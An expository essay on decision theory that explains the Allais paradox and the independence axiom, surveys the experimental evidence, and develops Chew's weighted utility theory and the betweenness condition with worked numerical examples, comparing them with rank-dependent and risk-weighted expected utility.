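# Weighted utility theory and the betweenness response to the Allais paradox

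## The independence axiom and the choices that violate it

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses under uncertainty. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and prefers the option with the higher average utility, weighted by probability. One of the theory's conditions on preference, the independence axiom, has drawn objections since 1953, when the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that many people find sensible but that together violate the axiom. Weighted utility theory, which the economist Soo Hong Chew developed with Kenneth MacCrimmon in 1979 and then alone in 1983, replaces independence with a weaker condition called betweenness and allows Allais's choices.

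### Lotteries, mixtures and four axioms

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. A mixture of two lotteries P and Q, written αP + (1 − α)Q, is the lottery that yields P with probability α and Q otherwise, reduced to its final outcomes. Let P be $100 for sure and Q a coin flip between $200 and nothing. Their even mixture pays $100 with probability 0.5, $200 with probability 0.25, and nothing with probability 0.25. The reduction assumes that the agent cares about the final probabilities, not how many stages produce them.

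If a lottery P yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

EU(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive this formula from preferences alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives a version that uses four axioms. Here P ≽ Q means "P is at least as good as Q", and P ~ Q means "P and Q are equally good".

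- Completeness: for any P and Q, either P ≽ Q or Q ≽ P.
- Transitivity: if P ≽ Q and Q ≽ R, then P ≽ R.
- Continuity: if P ≽ Q and Q ≽ R, then some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- Independence: for any P, Q and R, and any α above 0 and up to 1, P ≽ Q if and only if αP + (1 − α)R ≽ αQ + (1 − α)R.

An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

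Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers. The axiom allows goods to complement each other, although some early critics thought it did not. *The Early Debates*, on the HET Website, illustrates this with two travel agencies. One offers a ticket to Paris, the other a ticket to London, and you prefer Paris. Both then announce a 20% chance that you will get vouchers for London theatres instead of the ticket. Vouchers go well with a trip to London, but you will never get both, so they give you no reason to switch agencies. The axiom is appealing mainly because the outcomes of a lottery exclude one another.

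### Two pairs of choices

Allais stated his example in francs, with prizes of 100 million and 500 million. The usual dollar version has four lotteries.

| Lottery | Chance of $5M | Chance of $1M | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| L2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| L3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| L4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Offered L1 or L2, many people take the sure million. Offered L3 or L4, many of the same people take L4, since 10% is hardly worse than 11% and the prize is five times as large. No utility function fits both choices:

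L1 over L2: u(1M) > 0.10u(5M) + 0.89u(1M) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1M) > 0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0).

L4 over L3: 0.10u(5M) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1M) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1M).

The two conclusions contradict each other whatever the utilities are. To see that independence is the axiom at fault, let K be the lottery that pays $5M with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. L1 gives a 0.11 chance of $1M, and L2 gives a 0.11 chance of playing K. In both, the remaining 0.89 pays $1M. L3 and L4 are the same as L1 and L2, respectively, except that the remaining 0.89 pays nothing. Under independence, both choices therefore depend only on whether a sure million is better than K.

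Allais had another example, now known as the common-ratio effect. In its most familiar version the agent chooses between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, and then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Many people take the sure 3,000 and then the 20% chance of 4,000. Set u(0) = 0, which the free choice of zero point allows:

3,000 for sure over the 80% chance: u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000).

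The 20% chance over the 25% chance: 0.2u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000), so 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000).

Again, no such u exists. Each later option is a 25% chance of the corresponding earlier option and a 75% chance of nothing, which divides every chance of winning by four.

### The probability triangle

In 1950 the economist Jacob Marschak introduced a diagram that represents every lottery over three fixed outcomes, here nothing, $1M and $5M, as a point in a right-angled triangle. The horizontal axis shows the probability of the worst outcome and the vertical axis shows the probability of the best. The remaining probability is that of the middle outcome. L1 is at the origin, L2 at (0.01, 0.10), L3 at (0.89, 0) and L4 at (0.90, 0.10). A mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between them, and lotteries improve as one moves up and to the left.

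Independence makes indifference curves, which connect equally good lotteries, straight and parallel. If P ~ Q, then mixing both with Q gives αP + (1 − α)Q ~ Q, so every mixture of P and Q is as good as either, and the indifference curve through them is straight. Mixing both P and Q with a lottery R off that line shrinks the segment from P to Q towards R without changing its direction. Independence requires the new endpoints to be equally good, so the curves are parallel. Their common slope is [u(1M) − u(0)] / [u(5M) − u(1M)], and for given prizes a steeper slope corresponds to greater risk aversion.

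Moving from L1 to L2, or from L3 to L4, means going 0.01 to the right and 0.10 up, a slope of 10. An agent prefers L1 to L2 if its indifference lines near the origin are steeper than 10, and prefers L4 to L3 if its lines near the bottom right corner are flatter than 10. Parallel lines all have the same slope, so they cannot produce both preferences. The Allais choices require lines that are steeper near the better lotteries and flatter near the worse ones, a pattern economists call "fanning out". The common-ratio choices also require this pattern, with a critical slope of 4. Straight lines can produce the choices in both examples, and weighted utility keeps the lines straight while letting them fan out.

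### How often people choose this way

The modern experimental literature starts from Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979). Of their subjects, 80% chose a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to a "certainty effect", by which people give too much weight to outcomes they regard as certain relative to merely probable ones.

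Later experiments have given less uniform results. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) reanalysed 14,909 pairs of choices from 143 experimental designs. In 85 designs, or 59%, the usual violation clearly outnumbered its mirror image, which is taking the gamble in the first choice and the better chance of the smaller prize in the second. Neither prevailed in 43 designs, and the mirror image prevailed in 15. The evidence for the Allais paradox is weaker. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) examined 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It appeared in 38 experiments, while 27 showed no systematic pattern and 16 showed the reverse.

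How often people violate expected utility depends heavily on the size of the prizes. Blavatskyy and colleagues' collection of experiments includes three that Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller ran in one laboratory with Allais's probabilities. When the prizes were imaginary millions, 36% of subjects violated expected utility in one direction or the other, compared with 5% when the prizes were small and imaginary and 8% when they were small and real. The presentation of the lotteries also affects people's choices. In John Conlisk's 1989 study, 44% of subjects who saw the lotteries as plain lists of probabilities made the Allais choices and 7% made the reverse ones. Among other subjects, who saw the same lotteries unfold in stages, 11% made the Allais choices and 17% made the reverse ones.

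A more basic doubt is that random error alone can produce a common-ratio effect. Dividing the chances of winning by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so an expected utility maximiser whose errors have a fixed typical size will err more often in the scaled-down choice. If the errors follow a logistic curve, someone who takes the sure 3,000 on 80% of occasions will take the 25% chance of 3,000 on only about 59%. An experimenter who compares the two rates will record a common-ratio effect, even though this person has no special preference for certainty. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 participants for the amounts that would make two options equally good, in both the full and the scaled-down version. An expected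 utility maximiser's two answers should agree apart from error. They found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that averages of stated amounts are also misleading under the same model of errors, unless the agent is exactly risk neutral. They prefer to test whether the majority switches from one option to the other. Errors in that model can pull a rate of 80% down towards 50% but not below it, and Kahneman and Tversky's rate fell to 35%. By this stricter standard, 41% of the 143 designs show the common-ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. In the 2024 experiments, 10% show each.

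The majority test is not conclusive. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) point out that a population mixing expected utility maximisers of opposite tastes can also cross the halfway line. But a test lenient enough to allow for every such mixture detects almost no violations. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 samples of choices by agents who violate expected utility, and the lenient test detected the violation in 3 of them, compared with 9,727 for the majority test.

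The choice of probabilities seems to explain a good part of the disagreement. In the 2026 study, 2,102 participants faced problems at 20 combinations of probabilities. Both effects appeared near the classic numbers, but over much of the remaining range the common-ratio effect was modest and the Allais effect was reversed. Participants also tended to prefer a mixture of a sure amount and a gamble to either alone, which is evidence against betweenness as well as independence. The older literature had missed most of this range, since 42% of the Allais experiments used Allais's own probabilities. In those experiments, the Allais pattern was more common than its reverse by 17 percentage points on average, while in the others it was less common by 3 points.

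So the pattern looks genuine for large prizes and numbers like Allais's, but it is not a general law of how people choose. This limit matters less for the theory of rationality than one might expect, because Allais offered his example as an argument about what it is reasonable to prefer. According to Mongin (2017), decision theorists did not treat it mainly as an empirical refutation until the late 1970s. If even a few clear-headed people choose L1 and L4 and stand by their choice, anyone who calls them irrational should give a reason.

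### Mistake, misdescription, or too strong an axiom

One reply is that the choices are simply mistakes. The best case for it comes from letting 100 numbered tickets settle the lotteries.

| Ticket drawn | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1M | nothing | $1M | nothing |
| 2–11 | $1M | $5M | $1M | $5M |
| 12–100 | $1M | $1M | nothing | nothing |

If the ticket is 12 or higher, L1 pays the same as L2, and L3 pays the same as L4. If it is 11 or lower, L1 pays the same as L3, and L2 pays the same as L4. Someone who picks L1 and L4 is therefore letting tickets 12 and above influence the choice, even though the choice doesn't affect what those tickets pay. The statistician Leonard Savage, who built his own version of expected utility on this idea, is said to have made the Allais choices when he first saw them, and he changed his mind after setting out the lotteries by ticket. Conlisk's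 results fit this diagnosis, since the Allais pattern faded once subjects could see the stages, but they don't prove it. Breaking the lotteries into rows also hides the one feature that people who favor L1 care about, which is that it never pays zero.

Others accept both the axiom and the choices but argue that the outcomes are misdescribed. Getting nothing from L2 means having turned down a certain million, which may hurt in a way that getting nothing from L4 does not. If outcomes should include everything the agent cares about, as most decision theorists now hold, this disappointment is part of the outcome. The choices can then satisfy the axiom. Suppose u(0) = 0, u(1M) = 1 and u(5M) = 1.2, and the disappointment in L2 lowers the utility of getting nothing by d. L4 beats L3, by 0.12 to 0.11, and L1 beats L2 if 1 > 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.01d, that is, if d is more than 1. The disappointment must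 therefore lower utility by more than the whole difference between a million and nothing, though a milder disappointment would be enough if u(5M) were closer to 1.1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two worries about this strategy. First, if a theorist may split an outcome in two whenever a preference breaks the axiom, no preference ever breaks it and the theory is empty. Second, completeness requires preferences over every lottery one can build from the outcomes, including impossible ones, such as a certainty of "nothing, with regret at having passed up a sure million" when there was no sure million to pass up. Someone may also choose L1 and L4 while expecting to feel no regret, because a guarantee seems worth having. Redescription does little to explain these choices unless the missing guarantee itself counts as part of the outcome, and then the charge of emptiness is hard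 to resist.

That person provides the best evidence for the view that the axiom is too strong. Only one outcome of a lottery can occur, but it does not follow that the lottery's value is a sum of separate contributions from each outcome. A lottery as a whole has a worst case and a spread, which no single outcome has. For example, two people might both prefer one cup of coffee to a coin flip between two cups and none. One of them can't tolerate a second cup, while the other enjoys every cup equally but wants to be sure of getting one. Expected utility theory can explain both preferences only by making the second cup worth less than the first, which is false for the person who enjoys every cup equally.

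The same restriction has odd effects when the stakes are larger. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse, at any level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Hardly anyone is that timid, and an agent who could dislike risk for its own sake could refuse the first bet without having to refuse the second.

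Critics' main objection to giving up the independence axiom is that an agent without it can be led through a series of choices to pay for something it could have kept for free. Whether this can happen depends on what replaces the axiom. From here on, the working assumption is that independence is too strong and should be replaced by something weaker.

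## Betweenness and Chew's weighted utility

A replacement for independence should drop the part of the axiom that the Allais choices violate and, ideally, keep the rest. Betweenness is one candidate. In what follows, P ≻ Q means "P is better than Q", and α is any number strictly between 0 and 1.

- If P ≻ Q, then P ≻ αP + (1 − α)Q ≻ Q.
- If P ~ Q, then P ~ αP + (1 − α)Q ~ Q.

Under betweenness, a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them, and is as good as both when they are equally good. Akita (2024) shows in *A Simple Proof of the Representation Theorem for Betweenness Preferences* that the second condition follows from the first if preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. If P ~ Q and we replace Q with a slightly worse lottery, a mixture of P and the worse lottery must rank between the two, and the gap between them closes as the worse lottery approaches Q.

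Betweenness is independence with the third lottery restricted to P or Q. If the third lottery is Q, independence requires that P ≽ Q if and only if αP + (1 − α)Q ≽ Q, because mixing Q with itself changes nothing. If it is P, independence requires that P ≽ Q if and only if P ≽ αQ + (1 − α)P. Betweenness does not restrict preferences when P and Q are mixed with any other lottery.

Betweenness allows the Allais choices. K is the lottery that pays $5M with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. L1 is a sure million and L2 is a mixture of that million and K, so betweenness implies that anyone who prefers L1 to L2 must prefer the sure million to K. But L3 and L4 mix the million and K, respectively, with a third lottery that pays nothing, so betweenness allows either preference between them. Betweenness also allows the common-ratio choices, because the second pair again comes from mixing each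 lottery in the first pair with nothing.

In the probability triangle, betweenness keeps indifference curves straight but lets their slopes differ, provided the lines don't cross inside the triangle.

An agent that satisfies betweenness doesn't mind letting a coin decide between two equally good lotteries. Dekel (1986) argues in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty* that this matters in game theory. A Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', may require players to randomise. Players who ranked a mixture below the equally good options it combines would refuse to randomise, and the usual proof that an equilibrium exists would fail.

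### The formula, with numbers

Weighted utility satisfies betweenness and has a simple formula. Besides a utility u(x), each outcome x has a positive weight w(x), and the value of a lottery is

V(P) = [p₁w(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)u(xₙ)] / [p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)].

V is the average utility of the outcomes, where each outcome counts in proportion to its probability times its weight. If every outcome has the same weight, the weights cancel and V is expected utility.

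Suppose the Allais outcomes $0, $1M and $5M have utilities of 0, 0.85 and 1 and weights of 2, 1 and 1.

| Lottery | Sum of p·w·u | Sum of p·w | Value | Value if w = 1 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| L2 | 0.8565 | 1.01 | 0.848 | 0.857 |
| L3 | 0.0935 | 1.89 | 0.0495 | 0.0935 |
| L4 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 0.0526 | 0.100 |

The agent takes L1 and L4, as Allais expected. With equal weights it would take L2 and L4, and no utility for the million would give both L1 and L4, because L1 beats L2 only if that utility is above 10/11 and L4 beats L3 only if it is below 10/11. Doubling the weight on winning nothing lowers the first limit to about 0.833 and the second to about 0.904, so any utility between them gives both choices.

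To see why, let W(P) be the sum of p·w for a lottery P, which is its average weight. The formula for a mixture is then

V(αP + (1 − α)R) = [αW(P)V(P) + (1 − α)W(R)V(R)] / [αW(P) + (1 − α)W(R)].

This is an average of V(P) and V(R) with positive coefficients, so it lies between them, and betweenness holds. Independence fails because the coefficients depend on W. K has a value of 0.833, slightly below the million's 0.85, so mixing some of K into the million makes it worse. But K has an average weight of 1.09, against the million's 1. When each is mixed with an 89% chance of nothing, K counts for more in the average than the million does, and the extra weight outweighs its lower value.

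The theory also permits the opposite choices, which subjects made in some of the experiments. If winning nothing has a weight of 0.5 and winning the million has a utility of 0.93, the agent chooses L2 and L3.

Weighted utility accounts for the common-ratio choices in the same way. Suppose that winning nothing again has a utility of 0 and a weight of 2, and that 3,000 and 4,000 have utilities of 0.72 and 1, each with a weight of 1.

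3,000 for sure: 0.72. An 80% chance of 4,000: 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.667.

A 25% chance of 3,000: 0.18 / (0.25 + 1.5) = 0.103. A 20% chance of 4,000: 0.2 / (0.2 + 1.6) = 0.111.

As both chances are scaled down from the first pair, the preference switches when the chance of 3,000 falls below 5/7, or about 71%.

### Lines through one point

A lottery has value s exactly when the sum of p·w·(u − s) over its outcomes is zero. In the probability triangle for the Allais example, the lotteries of value s form a straight line with slope (0.85 + s)/0.15. The slope increases with s, so the lines fan out. The slope is about 11.3 at L1, above the critical slope of 10, and about 6 near L3 and L4, below it.

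When extended beyond the triangle, these lines all pass through the point (−1, −11.3). There the sum of p·w·u and the sum of p·w are both zero, so the formula gives 0/0 and every value of s fits. The point must lie outside the triangle because the sum of p·w cannot be zero when the weights are positive and the probabilities are genuine. HET Website's *Alternative Expected Utility* explains that the lines cross only at "negative" probabilities, so the crossing doesn't make preferences intransitive. With equal weights, the sum of p·w is never zero and the lines are parallel. Chew and Epstein (1989), in *A Unifying Approach to Axiomatic Non-expected Utility Theories*, describe them as meeting at infinity.

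According to *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020), when there are three outcomes, the point where the indifference lines meet and the direction in which lotteries improve around it determine the agent's whole ranking. In the example, lotteries improve counterclockwise.

### From averages to axioms

Chew and MacCrimmon introduced the theory in 1979. In his dissertation, *Two representation theorems and their application to decision theory*, Chew (1980) called it "alpha utility theory" and derived it from a question about averages. A quasilinear mean applies an increasing function to each number, averages the results and then applies the function's inverse to that average. If the function is the logarithm, this gives the geometric mean. An expected utility maximiser's certainty equivalent, the sure sum exactly as good as a lottery, is also a quasilinear mean, with the utility function u as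 the increasing function.

Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya had characterised these means by a condition much like independence. If two distributions have the same mean, mixing each with a third distribution in the same proportion produces two distributions that also have the same mean. Chew derived the weighted formula by allowing the two proportions to differ. The published version, *A Generalization of the Quasilinear Mean* (Chew, 1983), applied the formula to income inequality as well as to the Allais paradox. Economists can measure inequality using the income that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone received it. This income is a certainty equivalent, with shares of the population in place of probabilities.

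For lotteries, Chew's substitution axiom runs as follows. Suppose P ~ Q. Then for every α strictly between 0 and 1 there is a β strictly between 0 and 1 such that, for every lottery R,

αP + (1 − α)R ~ βQ + (1 − β)R.

Independence would require β to equal α. Under weighted utility, β can differ from α but must be the same for every R. In the Allais example, a sure $1M is as good as a 91.9% chance of $5M, and this chance has an average weight of 1.08. An even mixture of the sure $1M with any R is therefore as good as a mixture of the 91.9% chance, with probability 0.48, and R, with probability 0.52. For example, both mixtures have a value of 0.283 if R is nothing and 0.925 if R is $5M.

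Peter Fishburn derived weighted utility differently, by adding transitivity to a theory he had developed that allows cyclic preferences. *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1988) lists three equivalent sets of axioms for weighted utility, due to Chew, Yutaka Nakamura and Fishburn. Fishburn's set uses a symmetry condition in place of the substitution axiom.

### What betweenness alone allows

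The substitution axiom implies the second condition of betweenness, since setting R = Q reduces the right-hand side to Q and gives αP + (1 − α)Q ~ Q. The converse fails. Given continuity, betweenness guarantees a suitable β for each α and R, because αP + (1 − α)R ranks between Q and R, so some mixture of Q and R must be equally good. Weighted utility also requires that, for a given α, the same β work for every R.

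This addition is open to challenge. Fishburn imagines someone who finds the two options in each of these pairs equally good:

- nothing for sure, or an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $1,000;
- an even chance of winning $2,000 or getting nothing, or an 80% chance of winning $2,000 and a 20% chance of losing $1,000;
- an even chance of losing $1,000 or getting nothing, or a 30% chance of winning $2,000 and a 70% chance of losing $1,000.

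To test these preferences against weighted utility, we can give the loss a utility of 0, the win a utility of 1, and both a weight of 1, which the theory always permits. The first pair then fixes the utility of getting nothing at 0.5. The second pair requires getting nothing to have a weight of 2/3, while the third requires a weight of 3/2. No weighted utility function fits these preferences, but they are consistent with betweenness because the three indifference lines don't cross. The preferences don't look foolish either, since getting nothing is the bad result in the second pair and the good result in the third, and this person may weight it differently for that reason. An argument for betweenness is therefore not enough to support weighted utility.

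Dekel worked out what follows from betweenness without the substitution axiom, given standard conditions of ordering, continuity and monotonicity. The result is implicit expected utility. Its utility function has two arguments, the outcome and a level of value s, scaled so that the worst outcome always has utility 0 and the best always has utility 1. The value of a lottery is the one s that solves

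p₁u(x₁, s) + … + pₙu(xₙ, s) = s.

If we draw lines parallel to one indifference line across the whole triangle, they describe an expected utility maximiser with utility function u(x, s), where s is the level of the original line. Each indifference line gives a utility function in this way, so the agent's utility function changes with the quality of the lotteries it is considering.

For the Allais agent, for example, the utility of $1M on Dekel's scale is 0.85 + 0.075s, where s is the chance of $5M, with nothing otherwise, that is as good as the lottery in question. Near L1, s is 0.919 and the utility of $1M is also 0.919, which is above the limit of 10/11, so the agent prefers L1 to L2. Near L3 and L4, s is about 0.1 and the utility is about 0.86, which is below the limit, so the agent prefers L4 to L3. Under weighted utility, u(x, s) is always linear in s, as it is here. Betweenness alone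 also allows it to be a curve, provided that the equation still has exactly one solution for every lottery.

Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion (1991) is another special case of implicit expected utility. Its weights depend on whether an outcome is better or worse than the lottery as a whole. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2018), in *An Explicit Representation for Disappointment Aversion and Other Betweenness Preferences*, write the lottery's value as a weighted average of utilities. Outcomes with utility no higher than that value get a weight of 1 + β, and the rest get a weight of 1. The parameter β is a fixed number above −1 and is positive for an agent averse to disappointment. Since the weights depend on the lottery's value, one has to solve an equation to find that value.

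With β = 1 and the utilities used above, Gul's theory gives the same values for L1 to L4 as weighted utility, because $0 is the only outcome that disappoints in L2, L3 or L4. The theories differ when $1M disappoints. For an even chance of $5M or $1M, weighted utility gives a value of 0.925, while Gul's theory gives 0.90 because it doubles the weight on $1M. We therefore cannot tell from Allais's own choices whether the extra weight belongs to an outcome itself or to its falling short of the lottery's value.

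### When more money is always better

Not every choice of weights is sensible. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance for some level. An agent that wants more money should prefer the dominant lottery. Under weighted utility it does so if

w(x)(u(x) − s) rises with x for every attainable value s.

Suppose a lottery has value s, so that the sum of p·w·(u − s) is zero. If some probability moves from an outcome to a better one, the condition makes the sum positive, so the new lottery is worth more than s. Dekel proved the corresponding result for betweenness in general, where the condition is that u(x, s) rises with x at every s.

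In the Allais example, s runs from 0 to 1, and the three quantities are −2s for nothing, 0.85 − s for $1M and 1 − s for $5M. They increase with the prize at every s, so the agent respects dominance. The same is true in the common-ratio example, where 0.72 replaces 0.85.

Doubling the weight of the million as well makes the condition fail at s = 0, because 2 × 0.85 is more than 1. A 10% chance of $1M is then worth 0.17 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.085, while a 10% chance of $5M is still worth 0.0526, so the agent would choose the smaller prize at the same odds. Betweenness does not rule this out, so the dominance condition is a separate requirement.

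### What the weight could mean

A weight of 2 on winning nothing can be read as a mistake about the odds. Chew pointed out that the weighted mean of a distribution is an ordinary quasilinear mean of a reweighted distribution. In L2, the 1% chance of nothing counts as about 2%, and in L4 the 90% chance counts as about 95%. Someone who maximised expected utility but misjudged the probabilities in exactly this way would make the same choices.

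The other reading of the same formula is that the agent knows the odds but gives bad outcomes more weight when judging how good a lottery is. Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, defend a reading of this kind, on which the weights are part of a reasonable attitude to risk.

The agent's choices in the Allais example also don't show that it gives the $0 outcome double weight. It ranks every lottery exactly as it would if $0 and $5M both had a weight of 1, and $1M had a weight of 0.925 and a utility of 0.919. The weights and utilities are unique only under a convention. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026), for example, sets the weights of the best and worst outcomes to 1. So the claim that this agent overestimates the chance of getting $0 needs evidence beyond its preferences between lotteries, such as evidence of what it believes the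 odds are. If it reports a 1% chance of $0 in L2, would bet at those odds, and still prefers L1, it is hard to argue that it distorts the probability.

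## How weighted utility differs from rank-dependent and risk-weighted utility

Under weighted utility, an outcome's weight depends on its probability and on what the outcome is. In the better-known alternatives, rank-dependent utility and risk-weighted expected utility (REU), the weight depends on the outcome's probability and its rank among the lottery's outcomes. The economist John Quiggin introduced rank-dependent utility in 1982 to describe behaviour, while the philosopher Lara Buchak defends REU as an account of rational choice. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that the two are formally identical and differ only in interpretation.

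### Weights that depend on rank

To calculate REU, list the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. Start with the utility of the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to reach. Then add each further step up in utility, multiplied by a function r of the chance of getting at least that far:

REU(P) = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and if r(p) = p, REU is expected utility. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) says that r(p) measures how important the top p-portion of outcomes is to the agent. If r is convex, as r(p) = p² is, the agent gives proportionally less weight to benefits it is less likely to get. Buchak calls such an agent risk-avoidant.

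Suppose r(p) = p² and the Allais outcomes $0, $1M and $5M have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Lottery | Calculation | REU | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| L2 | 0.99² × 0.5 + 0.10² × 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.545 |
| L3 | 0.11² × 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.055 |
| L4 | 0.10² × 1 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

The agent takes L1 and L4, so REU also permits the Allais choices. In L2 the 1% chance of nothing gets a weight of 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, much as it did under weighted utility, but here it gets the extra weight because it is the worst outcome. The weight on $1M also depends on its rank, so it is 75% in an even chance of $1M or $5M, where $1M is the worse outcome, and 25% in an even chance of $1M or nothing, where it is the better one.

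One technical advantage of REU is that, as long as r is strictly increasing, every outcome has a positive weight and the agent respects stochastic dominance. Weighted utility needs a separate condition to ensure this.

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, doubt that REU accounts for the Allais choices. The calculation above treats $1M as a final outcome, but a new millionaire still faces all of life's other risks, so even L1 is a gamble. They find that when those risks are included in one natural way, Buchak's model is risk-seeking in the Allais case. Weighted utility handles this change of scale better. If a prize is itself a lottery, the formula for mixtures treats it as a single outcome whose utility is the lottery's value and whose weight is the lottery's average weight. The later risks may change those two numbers, but once the numbers are known, the details of the risks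 can be ignored.

### A coin toss between equally good options

Take an REU agent with r(p) = p², a sure outcome of utility 0.25, and an even chance of utility 1 or 0. The even chance is worth 0.5² × 1 = 0.25, so the two options are equally good. A fair coin toss between them gives a 25% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of 0.25 and a 25% chance of 0. Its value is

0.75² × 0.25 + 0.25² × 0.75 = 0.1875.

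Betweenness requires the toss between the two options to be worth 0.25, because each option is worth 0.25. A weighted-utility agent that gives the outcome of utility 0 a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1 is also indifferent between the two options, since it values the even chance at 0.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.25. It values the toss at (0.125 + 0.25) / (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.75), which is also 0.25.

A formula in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility* (Chew, Epstein and Segal, 1991) helps explain the REU agent's loss. With r(p) = p², the value of a lottery is the expected utility of the worse of two independent draws from it, because p² is the chance that both draws reach a given level. In the coin toss, both draws come from the same option half the time, and the worse one then averages 0.25. Otherwise, one draw is the sure 0.25 and the other is 1 or 0, so the worse one averages 0.125. Averaging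 the two cases gives the coin toss a value of 0.1875.

The probability triangle also shows this. With the Allais utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, the REU of a lottery is half its squared distance from the bottom right corner, where the agent is certain to get nothing. Indifference curves are therefore circular arcs around that corner. Mixtures of two lotteries on the same arc lie on the straight line between them, which passes closer to the corner, so every mixture of two equally good lotteries is worse than both.

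Only r(p) = p avoids the conflict for all lotteries, so a rank-dependent agent who obeys betweenness maximises expected utility. Chew and Epstein state that expected utility is the only member the two families share. For three outcomes and a smooth r with a positive slope, this follows from the shape of the indifference curves. Rank-dependent curves generally bend, but they all have the same slope where they meet the long side of the triangle, on which the middle outcome has zero probability. Betweenness makes the curves straight, so each keeps that slope along its whole length and they are all parallel, as independence requires. Phade and Anantharam (2020), in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*, prove the same result for cumulative prospect theory, a rank-dependent theory that treats gains and losses separately.

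A rank-dependent agent can also prefer a mixture to both of its parts, if r exaggerates small probabilities. Phade and Anantharam give an example using lotteries from a 1990 paper by Drazen Prelec. Their agent values a 34% chance of $20,000 at 969 and a 17% chance of $30,000 at 932. A mixture that gives the first lottery with probability 16/17 and the second with probability 1/17 offers a 32% chance of $20,000 and a 1% chance of $30,000. The agent values it at 1,023, because the 1% chance counts as about 8%.

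### The argument for weighted utility

Williamson and Bottomley argue that weighted utility is the better theory of rational choice. Their case has four premises.

1. Expected utility theory prohibits some reasonable attitudes to risk.
2. Rational agents satisfy betweenness, and REU, which allows such attitudes, violates it.
3. Risk may reasonably matter differently when the stakes are different, but expected utility theory and REU do not allow this.
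4. Weighted utility allows the reasonable attitudes, satisfies betweenness and lets attitudes to risk vary with the stakes.

The claim about stakes concerns utility, since an REU agent whose utility for money is curved can treat small and large sums differently. But Easwaran shows that stretching the whole utility scale never changes how REU ranks lotteries. With r(p) = p², the value of an even chance between two outcomes is always a quarter of the way from the worse outcome to the better one. Under weighted utility, that fraction can depend on the outcomes. The agent in the earlier Allais example gives double weight to winning nothing, so it is cautious only when it could end up with nothing. It values an even chance of nothing or $5M a third of the way up from the worse outcome, and an even chance of $1M or $5M halfway up.

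This flexibility has a drawback, which Rabin's problem about small bets illustrates. Suppose someone values every dollar equally and would refuse, at any level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. An REU agent with r(p) = p² can refuse that bet and still accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining anything over $3,000. Under weighted utility, refusing the small bet requires the lower outcome to have more than 1.1 times the weight of the higher one, so the weight must fall by a factor of more than 1.1 with every extra $210 of wealth. Between $2,100 and $2,310, wealth rises by a factor of only 1.1, so the weight falls faster than wealth rises. The agent then prefers a tiny chance of having $2,100, and otherwise nothing, to the same chance of having $2,310. Weighted utility therefore cannot describe this person without violating dominance, while REU can. This means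 the premise about stakes doesn't settle the matter in favour of weighted utility, and the argument depends mostly on betweenness.

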